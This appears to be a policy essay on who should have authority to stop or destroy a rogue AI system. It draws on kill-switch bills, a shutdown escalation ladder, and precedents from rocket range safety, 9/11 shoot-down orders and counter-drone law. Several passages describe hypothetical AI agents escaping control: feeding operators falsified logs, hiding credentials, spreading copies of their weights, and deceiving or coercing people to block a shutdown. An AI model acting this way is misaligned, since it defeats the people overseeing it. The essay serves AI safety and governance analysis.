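# Who should have authority to order force against a rogue AI system

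## What it means to order force against an AI system

A rogue AI system is one that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. If such a system were doing serious harm, someone would have to decide whether and how to stop it. Engineers might revoke its passwords, or a utility might cut the electricity to the building it runs in. In the most extreme case, soldiers might destroy the machines, possibly killing people who work there or live nearby. The authority to decide could go to the company that built the system (the developer), a military commander, a civilian official, a head of government, a court or an international body.

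Ordering force against an AI system was mostly a subject for theorists until 2026. That year AI agents, programs that use a model to do long tasks on their own, launched unauthorised cyberattacks. By December, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), advocacy groups, technical experts and some industry leaders were urging Congress to intervene. Several legislators had already proposed "kill switch" laws. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

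### Loss of control

The emergency that would warrant such an order is usually called loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, defines it as situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

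Misuse and ordinary malfunction differ from loss of control. In misuse, a criminal uses a working model to attack a bank, for example, and the police can look for the criminal. In a malfunction, a system crashes or gives bad answers and its operator switches it off. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, explains that the distinction matters for anyone giving orders because misuse and malfunction both leave an owner whom the authorities can order to act. In a loss of control, such an order might change nothing, even if the owner obeys at once.

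Attacks by a foreign state, terrorists or a rogue AI can look alike from the outside. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack. The participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. An official who mistakes one for another could order force against the wrong target, such as a foreign state that did nothing.

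Definitions also differ in how much has to go wrong. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades incidents by severity and persistence into "deviation", "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, sets a much lower bar than RAND does. It covers any case, outside structured testing, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. One of its examples is a system altering its own safety restrictions without permission, which would count even if an engineer caught the change within hours and nobody was harmed.

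The wording matters because a statutory definition determines when someone's power begins. The bill's low bar is defensible for a power to pause a system, since waiting for catastrophe would defeat the purpose, but it would be too low for a power to use explosives. RAND's definition suits violent measures better, but it leaves much to judgement, and Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response at all.

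### How this differs from the debate over autonomous weapons

A better-known argument concerns weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) defines its standard terms: a human "in the loop" takes a direct part in the process, a human "on the loop" oversees a process that otherwise runs automatically, and a human "off the loop" is absent from it. The phrase "kill switch" also appears in that debate, where Open to Debate's *Wartime Kill Switch* (2025) uses it for a mechanism that shuts down or overrides an autonomous weapon in a conflict zone.

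When humans use force against an AI system, the system is the target, whereas in the debate over autonomous weapons the system applies the force and a human may be the target. Most of the case for keeping people in the loop of a weapon rests on the wrong of letting a machine decide who dies, and that objection barely applies when one program suspends another. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The objection applies in full when stopping the system means firing a missile at a building with people in it.

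### The escalation ladder

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses in six levels, from the most precise and cheapest to the least precise and costliest. The actors involved include deployers, which are companies that run a developer's model for their own purposes or for customers, and colocation data centres, which rent space and power to many firms at once. They also include transit providers, which carry traffic between networks, and internet exchanges, where networks join.

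| Rung | Action | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system conceals its activity, or no human is watching carefully enough |
| 2 | Voluntary disconnection from the network; revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds passwords, tokens or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
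| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled disconnection from the network | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Many private parties must act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnection from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent reaches computers outside US jurisdiction |

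Private companies hold the first four rungs. A government that wants to act there has to persuade them or go to court.

The white paper applies the ladder to a hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on rented machines. The developer's contract governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the agent, so rung 3 is unavailable from the start. Over several weeks the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and creates more accounts under the firm's billing relationship. Nobody has a complete list of those accounts, which rules out rung 2. Rung 1 fails because the agent is sending the firm falsified logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong.

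The case is invented, but Colgan and colleagues see early signs of its first two failures in real tests, where agents may have been able to evade monitoring and have used credentials unknown to their operators. They list four ways the upper rungs could fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people cannot agree quickly enough that the system has crossed the threshold. A capable system could cause all four by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, so multiplying four small probabilities together would give false reassurance. The last of the four is a failure of authority, which better engineering does not fix.

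Brown's ladder ends at the grid. Physical destruction is a natural seventh step, though the white paper does not include it. The armed forces would most likely carry it out, and it could range from wrecking one room of servers to bombing a site. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, has done a preliminary study of options against a rogue AI spread across the world. One is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which a nuclear weapon detonated far above the ground damages electronics over a huge area. Another is shutting down the global internet. Either would do enormous damage to society. Like the third step, physical destruction may miss copies of the AI in places the attacker has not looked.

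### Stop orders and destruction orders

"Kill switch" is a loose term. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) traces it to emergency shutdown systems in places like refineries and chemical plants, and describes many possible versions for AI, in hardware, software and networks. Each version can be narrow or broad. Cutting power to one chip and cutting power to a whole data centre are both interventions in infrastructure, but their side effects are very different. An order's position on the ladder is therefore only a rough guide to how much harm it will do.

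Whether anyone can undo the order matters more for the question of authority. A stop order pauses, restricts or switches off a system but leaves it recoverable. A destruction order permanently eliminates its hardware or its last copies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two models made by the developer Anthropic, which suspended access for everyone because it couldn't verify nationality in real time. That order was reversible. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the controls came off on 30 June and access returned the next day. The AI Kill Switch Act would also create only a power to stop systems, because a company receiving an order would have to preserve the model weights.

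Model weights are the stored numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. An air strike can destroy a data centre, but the model can still be run if a backup exists elsewhere. The most final order possible is to delete the last copy, which an engineer can do from a desk.

A mistaken stop order wastes money and interrupts service, but the official who gave it can reverse it. That is a good reason to let more junior people give stop orders, and on weaker evidence. But a pause can still do permanent harm. If a hospital depends on the system, or on the same power line, patients could die even if the pause leaves the system's weights intact. The bill takes some account of this by directing the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules.

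### Why "lethal" fits a machine awkwardly

Lethal force against a person targets one body, but an AI system may have thousands of copies running at the same time, and shutting down some of them leaves the rest running. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could host a copy are more numerous, smaller and harder to detect than the places that could have trained it. They concede that shutting down an agent is unlikely to work if it can re-establish itself faster than people can find it and issue an order.

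The target of such an order is not obvious, because an agent consists of a model plus a "harness", the surrounding code that gives the model its memory and tasks. The law professor Thinh Nguyen, quoted in USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet*, points out that a harness can be 20 to 30 lines long and can switch to another company's model when the first becomes unavailable. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee success. That seems too strong as a general rule, since an agent whose harness runs on one known server stops when the server does. But because a harness can switch models, an order naming only a model could leave the agent running.

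The most predictable deaths from an order to physically destroy an AI system are those of humans, such as technicians, guards, neighbours and patients. In this setting, "lethal force" therefore means physical force that destroys a system's hardware or is likely to kill people near it. The people at risk may have done nothing wrong and may not know the system exists.

All this assumes that the AI system has no claim on anyone. It has none under present law, since AI agents are not legal persons, as LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* notes. Moral status is a separate question. If an AI system had interests that counted for their own sake, a stop order would be somewhat like sedating it and deleting the last copy somewhat like killing it, though it is hard to say whether a thousand identical copies would be one victim or a thousand. An official could still order force against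 such a system, as against a human attacker, but would owe it some justification for using more force than the danger required. Preserving the weights would then also protect a possible victim.

### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Institutions that control dangerous force differ enormously, and comparing them requires asking the same things of each.

1. Who may give the order? The person who matters is the authorising official, whose decision makes the order lawful, and not the many people who advise. That official may also have granted permission beforehand for a subordinate to act when stated conditions are met. This is advance delegation, and it matters most when events move faster than a telephone call.
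2. On whose evidence? Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on developers' own testing and monitoring, with limited validation by outsiders. An official might have to judge a company's product on the company's word, or on logs that the system has falsified.
3. Who carries it out? Feldgoise and colleagues speak of "intervention owners", those with technical control over a given switch. An owner in this sense need not have developed the system or own it.
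4. Who can refuse, or appeal? A data centre operator may say no, and a soldier has a duty to disobey a plainly unlawful order. A court that hears the case after a stop order can restore the system. After a destruction order it can award money at most.
5. Who answers for it afterwards? Someone should have to explain a strike that killed people for no good reason, and also a decision to wait that turned out badly.

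Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how the decision would be carried out. The criticism is fair, and it is part of the reason for the third question. But who decides still matters, because a utility engineer who is able to cut the power needs a lawful instruction to do so, just as an official needs someone who can carry out the order.

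### The American chain of command

Most of the systems in question belong to American companies, so this section covers US law first. Under the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, the military chain of command ordinarily runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commanders, the senior officers who each direct US forces in a region or in a function such as cyber operations. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, advises the President and may pass on orders but does not command forces in the field. Within the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars the military from enforcing domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. The military would therefore face different legal limits in acting against a data centre in Virginia than against one overseas.

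The civilian departments are outside this chain of command. Homeland Security helps protect civilian networks, Commerce controls exports, Energy has emergency powers over the electrical grid, and Justice goes to court and oversees the FBI. Their heads answer to the President, and none of them can give orders to a combatant commander. Military and civilian leaders meet in the National Security Council, whose Principals Committee of cabinet-level officials makes recommendations to the President, who decides.

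No American statute in force appears to give any of these people specific authority to destroy a rogue AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in a House committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). A second bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is also in committee and comes closer to granting that authority. It would let a new Department of Artificial Intelligence order that dangerous systems be disconnected, modified or "rendered inoperative", according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The accord that President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September is voluntary. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could act swiftly within the law even to cut electrical power.

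Other governments have not obviously gone further. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, but that listing alone does not establish who may use force in response. Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US* that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026.

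An American president who wanted to destroy a rogue system today would therefore have to rely on general powers, either as commander in chief or under emergency statutes that Congress wrote for other dangers. A lecture published by LawAI predicts that presidents will do so, and puts the growth of emergency powers in AI crises first among five ways AI could concentrate authority in the White House.

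## The safety officer who can destroy a rocket

Range safety is the job of protecting people near a launch site from rockets that go off course. For decades, a range safety officer at Cape Canaveral in Florida, who was independent of the rocket's builders, had advance permission to blow it up in flight whether or not they agreed.

The Presidential Commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger reported that the US Air Force ran range safety at the Cape for all military and NASA launches. It said every major vehicle launched there carried explosives that the safety officer could set off by radio.

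### From tracking to explosion

Much of the work happens before launch, when analysts calculate where a failing rocket and its debris could fall and draw lines on a map to protect places where people live. A witness told the Presidential Commission that his team first worked out the largest explosion the shuttle could cause if nobody destroyed it. Their plan had a circular danger zone reaching 4,500 feet from the pad and an "impact limit line" about three miles to the west.

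During flight, radar follows a transponder on the rocket, and the rocket's guidance system radios down its own readings. The National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000) explains that this tracking must be accurate enough to calculate the instantaneous impact point, the spot where the rocket would come down if its thrust ended at that moment. This point is far ahead of the rocket, so a rocket still over the Atlantic can already threaten a town.

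If the impact point crosses a destruct line, the officer sends two coded radio signals. The first arms the charges and the second fires them. *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch facilities, describes the same sequence. Each vehicle carries at least two receivers with backup batteries, in case one fails. On the shuttle, the charges were long strips of explosive that could cut open the two solid rocket boosters and the external fuel tank. Cutting a rocket open ends its thrust, so the wreckage falls.

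### Who the officer answers to

The range safety officer belongs to the range and acts for its commander, not for the launch director who runs the countdown or the engineers who report on the state of the vehicle. The commander has to delegate the decision to destroy a rocket beforehand because a launch leaves no time to ask. According to *Moonport*, an agreement of 17 January 1963 between NASA's administrator, James Webb, and the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, confirmed that the Air Force held this authority.

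Kurt Debus, who ran NASA's launch centre in Florida, complained that NASA and its contractors felt uninformed about how the Air Force reached its decisions, including how it computed destruct areas and how much trajectory data it demanded for a new programme.

This is worth putting up with because a project has a lot to lose by destroying its own rocket. A former range safety officer at White Sands, a missile range in New Mexico, gave an example in an archived forum thread, *range safety officer*. He had told a politically powerful scientist that the wind was too strong and that his unguided research rocket would land outside the range. The scientist said he needed the data, a delay would put him over budget, and he was going to launch. The officer replied that he would destroy the rocket the instant it cleared the tower. This is one man's recollection, but the scientist's motives are easy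 to believe, and they are why he shouldn't make the decision. The officer also argued that "safety committees don't work in the crunch", because one person finally has to decide and accept responsibility.

The range also has leverage because a rocket can't launch without its approval. It can refuse or restrict a launch if the vehicle doesn't carry the equipment needed to destroy it.

### Explosives on a crewed spacecraft

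The range used that leverage in 1962. NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston asked to be excused from putting a destruct system in the Apollo spacecraft, because its engineers did not want astronauts carrying explosives to the Moon. The Range Safety Office responded by proposing severe restrictions on Apollo flights.

NASA approved the concept of a destruct system for the shuttle in 1974, when the design included ejection seats. The case for explosives was fairly easy to make then, because if the crew ejected, the empty shuttle would be uncontrollable and more dangerous to people below than a crewed one. But NASA deactivated the seats after the first four test flights, since it couldn't practically fit enough of them for larger crews. From then on, firing the charges on an intact shuttle during its first minutes of flight would have killed everyone aboard. The Presidential Commission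 called the choice to keep the charges "an emotional and controversial decision".

Wayne Hale, a NASA manager, recalls a Russian colleague asking why anyone would put a destruct package on a crewed spacecraft. In NASA's *Deputy of the Range*, Hale answers that Titusville, Cocoa Beach and other growing towns lay a few miles from the pads. Range officers showed astronauts a video of a Chinese village where burning pieces of a rocket had killed dozens of people.

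The charges were themselves dangerous, too. NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems* warns that badly made or badly tested equipment could detonate early, possibly killing the crew and people at the launch site.

The charges stayed, but NASA and the Air Force range agreed on the criteria for firing them. The Air Force safety officer could fire only if the shuttle had crossed the limits set before launch and was no longer in controlled flight, so a shuttle that crossed a limit with its pilots still steering did not meet the criteria. NASA's flight director in Houston decided whether the shuttle was still under control.

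### Challenger's boosters, 28 January 1986

Major Gerald Bieringer, the range safety officer for Challenger's last flight, wrote a statement about two hours after the accident, which the Presidential Commission printed. He put the first sign of trouble at about 76 seconds after launch, roughly three seconds after the shuttle had broken apart. His two sources for the impact point diverged, he heard that the vehicle had exploded, and he saw the fireball on a video monitor. By then the impact point displays were "jumping around wildly".

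Bieringer was about to recommend doing nothing, because the whole vehicle seemed to have exploded. Then he noticed a booster flying steadily towards the upper left of the screen. He thought it might endanger land or shipping and recommended to the senior range safety officer that they send the commands. He sent the arming signal, waited about 10 seconds, and sent the firing signal about 110 seconds after launch.

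By his own figures, about 34 seconds passed between the first sign and the firing signal, and he needed around 24 of them to understand what he was seeing and act. This fits an account in the Los Angeles Times (1986), in which the flight dynamics officer in Houston passed on the range's report of an explosion and, 30 seconds later, its report that it had sent the destruct signal.

How close the boosters came to hitting anyone is less certain. The Los Angeles Times' *Boosters Had to Be Destroyed When One Headed for Towns* reported two days later that one had appeared to veer towards the Florida coast. Bieringer's statement is more cautious than that headline and does not mention a booster crossing a line. The newspaper also reported that the explosions had destroyed any clues the boosters held, but salvage crews later recovered burned pieces that helped explain the accident. Destroying a machine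 still puts evidence at risk. The order to destroy the boosters did not contribute to the crew's deaths.

The written criteria were of little help. NASA's Marshall centre had predicted that boosters that separated early would tumble, and the range had based its rules on that. Instead, the boosters flew on, stable and under power. The range's data displays were useless after the explosion, and the Commission concluded that without live television the officer would not have sent the signals. Having an independent officer worked well that day because he could see for himself that the prediction was wrong.

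The Commission thought the accident had shown that the boosters needed some kind of destruct system. But the existing system could not destroy one component and spare another, so the Commission asked NASA and the Air Force to consider removing the charges from the external tank.

### Replacing the officer with onboard software

An autonomous flight safety system does the officer's job from inside the rocket. Before launch, engineers load the flight's limits into a computer with its own navigation sensors. The computer compares the rocket's position and speed with those limits and ends the flight if the rocket breaks one, without waiting for a radio signal. SpaceX flew a Falcon 9 from Florida with such a system in February 2017. Mahshie (2022), in *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*, described other launch companies adopting such systems at Cape Canaveral,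 where military crews had stood ready to destroy rockets remotely.

Software might have had better data than Bieringer did. A working unit on each booster would have tracked that booster's path, while he had to guess it from a television picture. But the software could have acted only on possibilities its designers had allowed for, and in 1986 the designers expected the boosters to tumble.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States. Its current rules, known as Part 450, took effect in 2021, and the FAA (2026) announced in March that all launch licensing now falls under them. *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), limits the risk to the public as a whole to an expected 1 × 10⁻⁴ casualties per launch, or an average of one casualty in every 10,000 launches. It limits any one member of the public's chance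 of becoming a casualty to one in a million per launch.

A second number determines what sort of abort system the rocket needs. "Conditional expected casualties" means the number of casualties to expect if a particular failure does happen, however unlikely it is. When an operator relies on aborting the flight to protect the public, the rules work like this:

- Above 1 × 10⁻² conditional expected casualties, the abort system must have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 percent confidence.
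- Between 1 × 10⁻³ and 1 × 10⁻², a less demanding standard applies.
- At or below 1 × 10⁻³, the operator can meet the rule on high-consequence accidents without an abort system.

Larson, Ricketson and Wilde (2021) told the industry in *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development* that some missions no longer need a flight safety system.

The same reliability standard covers ground equipment "if used", so an operator can put the whole system on the rocket. The system must end the flight when valid data show that the rocket has broken a limit, when the rocket is approaching a condition that could disable the abort system and might then break a limit, or when the tracking data are invalid and the rocket might break a limit.

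Part 450 also makes the safety check less independent than it was under the Air Force officer. The operator must appoint a mission director, who gives final approval to launch, and a safety official, who may examine everything and has direct access to the director. The director has to address the official's concerns, but both work within the operator's own safety organisation, and the operator specifies in its procedures who may issue an abort command. Another part of the eCFR requires the operator to give the FAA a console to monitor the countdown and a line to the mission director, but that provision doesn't give the FAA a destruct button. Most of the outside check now comes earlier, when the operator has to show the FAA its limits and how the system will apply them. A military range can still set conditions of its own.

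### What carries over to an AI system

Range safety depends on facts about rockets that mostly don't hold for AI systems. A rocket is in one place, and a safety officer can use its measured speed and position to calculate where it will land. Nobody can predict the harm from a rogue AI that way. An official could set a threshold at some number of stolen passwords or compromised companies, but that number would give only a rough estimate of the harm to come.

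An AI system, unlike a rocket, might also learn where its limits were and stay just inside them, or falsify the readings, as the agent in Brown's hypothetical case did with its logs. The officer's power over a rocket ends within minutes, when the rocket either falls or gets safely away. A rogue AI could remain dangerous for months, so an officer with the same authority over it would have much more power.

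Some of the rules would still work for AI. The most useful is probably the requirement to abort before the abort system fails, which would mean stopping an AI system once it started to gain control over its own off switch, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. Under the rule about invalid data, losing trustworthy monitoring of a dangerous system could be grounds for a pause. Treating that loss as grounds for destruction would be reckless, since a broken logging server might then be enough to justify an air strike. Part 450 also requires operators to design their limits to avoid any abort that would increase the total risk to the public compared with letting the rocket fly on. Anyone proposing to cut power to a hospital's data centre should have to make the same comparison.

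The argument for an independent officer also holds, because an AI company has the same reasons to carry on as the scientist at White Sands. But an outside officer who relies on the developer's logs isn't truly independent. The Air Force had its own means of tracking and watching the rocket, and an AI safety officer would need something similar. The officer would also need leverage like the range's, such as a rule that no powerful model may run without a shutdown mechanism the officer can use. Even then, the rocket precedent fits stop orders better than destruction orders. One person can reasonably decide alone whether a rocket has left its corridor, but not whether to bomb an occupied building.

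Automation makes it harder to say who gave the order. In 1986 investigators could read Bieringer's account of what he saw and why he fired. When software ends a flight, the people who wrote and approved its limits made the decision earlier, perhaps months before. Part 450 deals with this partly by making the licensee responsible for public safety. The operator must also submit its abort criteria in advance, record its safety communications and send the FAA a written report within five days of a mishap. OpenAI's planned automated shutdowns would need a similar record, including the name of whoever approved each trigger.

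That may be enough when a false alarm destroys an uncrewed rocket or loses a day's computing. If the software could fire on a crewed vehicle or an occupied data centre, someone would have to decide long beforehand which readings justified killing the people inside.

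## Shooting down hijacked aircraft and drones

About two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials gave two generals permission to order a hijacked airliner shot down, even with passengers aboard, if there was no time to consult anyone more senior. On the day of the attacks, the Vice President had given the shoot-down order, but the pilots flying under the military's air defence command never received it.

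### The order on 11 September 2001

According to the 9/11 Commission, officials before September 11, 2001 understood that only the President or the Secretary of Defense could order the military to shoot down a commercial aircraft. Planners also assumed that a hijacked plane would come from abroad, leaving time to identify it. If a plane was hijacked inside the United States, air traffic controllers were supposed to pass a request for help up to FAA headquarters, which would contact the Pentagon's command centre. The command centre would get approval from the Defense Secretary's office and send orders down through NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that defends North American airspace. A fighter would then follow five miles behind the plane and watch it.

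Controllers in Boston skipped most of those steps. At 8:37 they telephoned NORAD's northeastern sector directly, nine minutes before American Airlines Flight 11 hit the World Trade Center. That was the longest warning the military got of any of the four hijackings. Major General Larry Arnold, who commanded air defence for the continental United States, recalled telling the sector to launch fighters and saying "we'll get authorities later". He risked little by acting first, because he could call the fighters back if he was wrong.

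Vice President Dick Cheney reached a shelter under the White House at about 10:00. He and President George W. Bush both remembered a call in which Bush agreed that pilots could shoot at a plane that refused to divert. The 9/11 Commission found no documentary evidence of that call, though the records of the morning are incomplete. Between 10:10 and 10:15, a military aide told Cheney that a plane was 80 miles away and asked for authority to engage it. Cheney gave it, and gave it again when the aide returned and said the plane was 60 miles away. Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, suggested that Cheney confirm the authorization with Bush, and Cheney did so in a two-minute call at 10:18.

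The plane was United Airlines Flight 93, which had crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03. The Secret Service had been relying on a projection of its route and didn't know it had crashed. At about 10:30, people in the shelter heard of another hijacked plane 5 to 10 miles away. Cheney again told the military to shoot it down, but the aircraft was a medical evacuation helicopter.

The conditions for firing also changed as the order was relayed. The 9/11 Commission's *Memorandum for the Record*, a declassified staff paper from 2003, collects entries from military logs. Those entries and the Commission's final report together show at least four versions of the conditions within about half an hour.

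| Time | Who passed it on | When pilots could fire |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12 | White House shelter to the Pentagon's command centre | If they could confirm that the aircraft was hijacked |
| 10:16 | White House shelter to the Pentagon's command centre | At any aircraft heading for Washington without authorisation |
| 10:31 | Arnold's staff to NORAD's sectors, by instant message | If the aircraft did not respond |
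| About 10:42 | Secret Service to the Air National Guard at Andrews, near Washington, by telephone | If the lead pilot judged that an aircraft threatened the White House or the Capitol |

The commander of NORAD's northeastern sector did not pass on the 10:31 message because he was unaware of its ramifications, and two of his officers were unsure what pilots should do with it. NORAD's fighter pilots over New York and Washington had orders only to identify aircraft. At 10:39 Cheney told the Defense Secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that the pilots had their instructions and that he understood they had "already taken a couple of aircraft out". In fact, the NORAD pilots had not received the instructions, and no aircraft had been shot down. The pilots from Andrews were free to fire on their own judgement. Bush and Cheney said they had not known those planes were in the air, and the 9/11 Commission found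 no evidence that NORAD's headquarters knew either.

More junior people may have had the authority all along. The staff paper notes that NORAD's standing rules let its commander declare an aircraft hostile and order an attack, although their writers seem to have had foreign attackers in mind. But the people on duty did not act as if they had this authority. At 10:26, a quarter of an hour after Cheney's clearance reached the Pentagon, Arnold's headquarters told a sector that peacetime rules still applied and the country's leaders were working on changes. The lawyers the staff consulted doubted that any statute gave the President the power to order a shoot-down, but two staff members thought it came from his role as commander in chief.

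If Flight 93 had stayed in the air, NORAD would have had between 6 and 16 minutes to find it, get permission, pass on the order and intercept it. NORAD officials maintained that they would have managed this, but the 9/11 Commission was "not so sure".

### Standing permission for air defence commanders

The new rules gave Arnold authority over the 48 contiguous states and Lieutenant General Norton Schwartz authority over Alaska. The Independent's *USAF 'can shoot down hijacked planes'* quoted General Ralph Eberhart, the head of NORAD: "If there's time, we'd go all the way to the President." In *Making the Skies Safe* (2001), Rumsfeld said that an officer below the level of a combatant commander could hold the authority temporarily, but had to refer the decision upwards whenever time allowed.

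Practice mattered at least as much as permission. Two years after the attacks, Eberhart said in CBS News' *Preparing For The Unthinkable* that the military rehearsed shooting down an airliner at least twice a week. Crews had to authenticate any order, so that nobody could impersonate the President over the radio. He worried more that crews would be "trigger hesitant" than trigger happy, though he had never heard of anyone hesitating.

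By 2013 the decision to fire had passed from the highest levels of government to "engagement authorities" at regional air defence centres, according to a NORAD official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Noble Eagle Flies On* (2013). Pilots tell these officers what they see and may fire only on an order from them or in self-defence, so pilots no longer have the discretion that the Andrews pilots had in 2001. NORAD has not published the exact conditions for firing.

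The arrangement was not tested by a real suicide hijacking in its first 12 years. There were thousands of false alarms, however, and fighters and helicopters launched about 135 times a year nationwide. The intruders were almost always small planes whose pilots had strayed or missed a posted warning, and crews could usually turn them away or escort them to an airfield. This is decent evidence that delegation doesn't have to make people reckless, at least when they can fly alongside the target and look at it.

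When there is time, national leaders still make the decision. On a Friday evening in February 2023, NORAD detected an unidentified object over Alaska. According to the Pentagon's *Statement on Today's Actions by North American Aerospace Defense Command*, President Biden authorised fighters to shoot it down over Canada the next day, after a call with the Canadian prime minister. Canada regards a shoot-down over its territory as its own political decision, although a speaker recorded on openparliament.ca said the Americans might act alone if they saw a threat to the United States. Biden said days later that this object and two others shot down that weekend were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers.

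### Germany's refusal to kill the passengers

Germany passed a law that let its defence minister order the armed forces to shoot down an airliner if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else would stop it. Attempts to warn or divert the plane had to come first. Six people challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared the power void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*.

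The court held that shooting down a plane with innocent people aboard violates their right to life and their human dignity. Passengers in a hijacked plane are helpless, and a state that kills them to rescue others treats them as objects. The judges rejected the arguments that passengers consent to being shot down by boarding a plane, that people with only minutes to live have less right to life, and that passengers become part of a weapon when a hijacker takes over the cockpit.

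The judges also thought that officials on the ground would rarely be certain what was happening on board, and that they would have to decide very quickly because German airspace is so small. Flight 93 is a good reason to take this concern seriously, because its passengers fought back and the 9/11 Commission thought they may have saved the Capitol or the White House.

The court held that shooting down a plane carrying only the attackers would not violate their dignity, because they are responsible for their own danger. But the law was unconstitutional even in that case, because the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons at home in a disaster or grave accident. In July 2012 the court's full bench relaxed that rule for emergencies of catastrophic proportions, but required the federal government to decide collectively, even in urgent cases. In March 2013 the court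 struck down a provision that let the defence minister decide alone when time was short. A cabinet could hardly meet while a hijacked plane approached a city, so the court was accepting that Germany might sometimes be unable to act.

Drones carry no passengers, so the only obstacle to shooting them down is the limits on the armed forces. In January 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to let the military shoot down dangerous drones. After an election, the next government took up the idea again that autumn.

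The legal scholar Lepsius summarises the 2006 judgment as forbidding the state to cause the "deliberate death of innocent people". A defender of shooting would dispute that the deaths are deliberate, because the pilot aims at the plane and would be glad if everyone aboard survived. Commanders in war justify civilian deaths in a similar way. On this view, the passengers' deaths are a terrible side effect, and a government that lets the plane hit a full office tower fails the people in the tower without saving anyone on the plane.

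That defence is strong for an airliner minutes from its target, but weaker for a data centre running a rogue AI, because the technicians inside aren't about to die anyway. The military could often warn them to leave, though the system might notice the warning and move its copies. Someone who thinks the German court was wrong about airliners could therefore still object to bombing an occupied data centre.

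### Who may disable a drone in the United States

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft is a federal crime. An agency therefore needs an exemption from Congress to disable a drone, even over its own buildings. Until late 2025, four departments had such exemptions: Defense for certain military sites, Energy for nuclear sites, and Justice and Homeland Security for places such as federal prisons, the border and major public events.

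In December 2025 Congress extended the power to take down drones to more law enforcement agencies, including state and local police, if their officers have the proper training. The Independent's *What to know about the counter drone technology that triggered the closure* suggested that this could lead to more disputes between agencies like the one that had just closed a large city's airport.

### The laser at El Paso

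Late on 10 February 2026, the FAA ordered a ten-day halt to all flights up to 18,000 feet around El Paso, Texas, but lifted it about eight hours later. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the FAA and the military had dealt with an incursion by a Mexican cartel's drone.

That explanation seems incomplete. A senior general had told the Senate in 2024 that more than a thousand drones crossed the border each month, and they did not normally close airports. NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) cites an unnamed official who said the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of Homeland Security, use a high-energy laser against a suspected cartel drone earlier that week. The target now appeared to have been a party balloon. One of two sources in ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute over Pentagon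 laser* (2026) also called it a balloon.

The laser came from an Army base beside the airport. *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser triggered El Paso airspace* (Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to meet on 20 February to discuss the laser's risks to civilian flights, but the Pentagon wanted to use it sooner. The FAA's restriction would have expired the day after that meeting. Accounts differ on whether the FAA was reacting to CBP's shot or to the Pentagon's plans for further use. All rely on anonymous sources, but they broadly agree that nobody had settled the safety questions with the FAA first.

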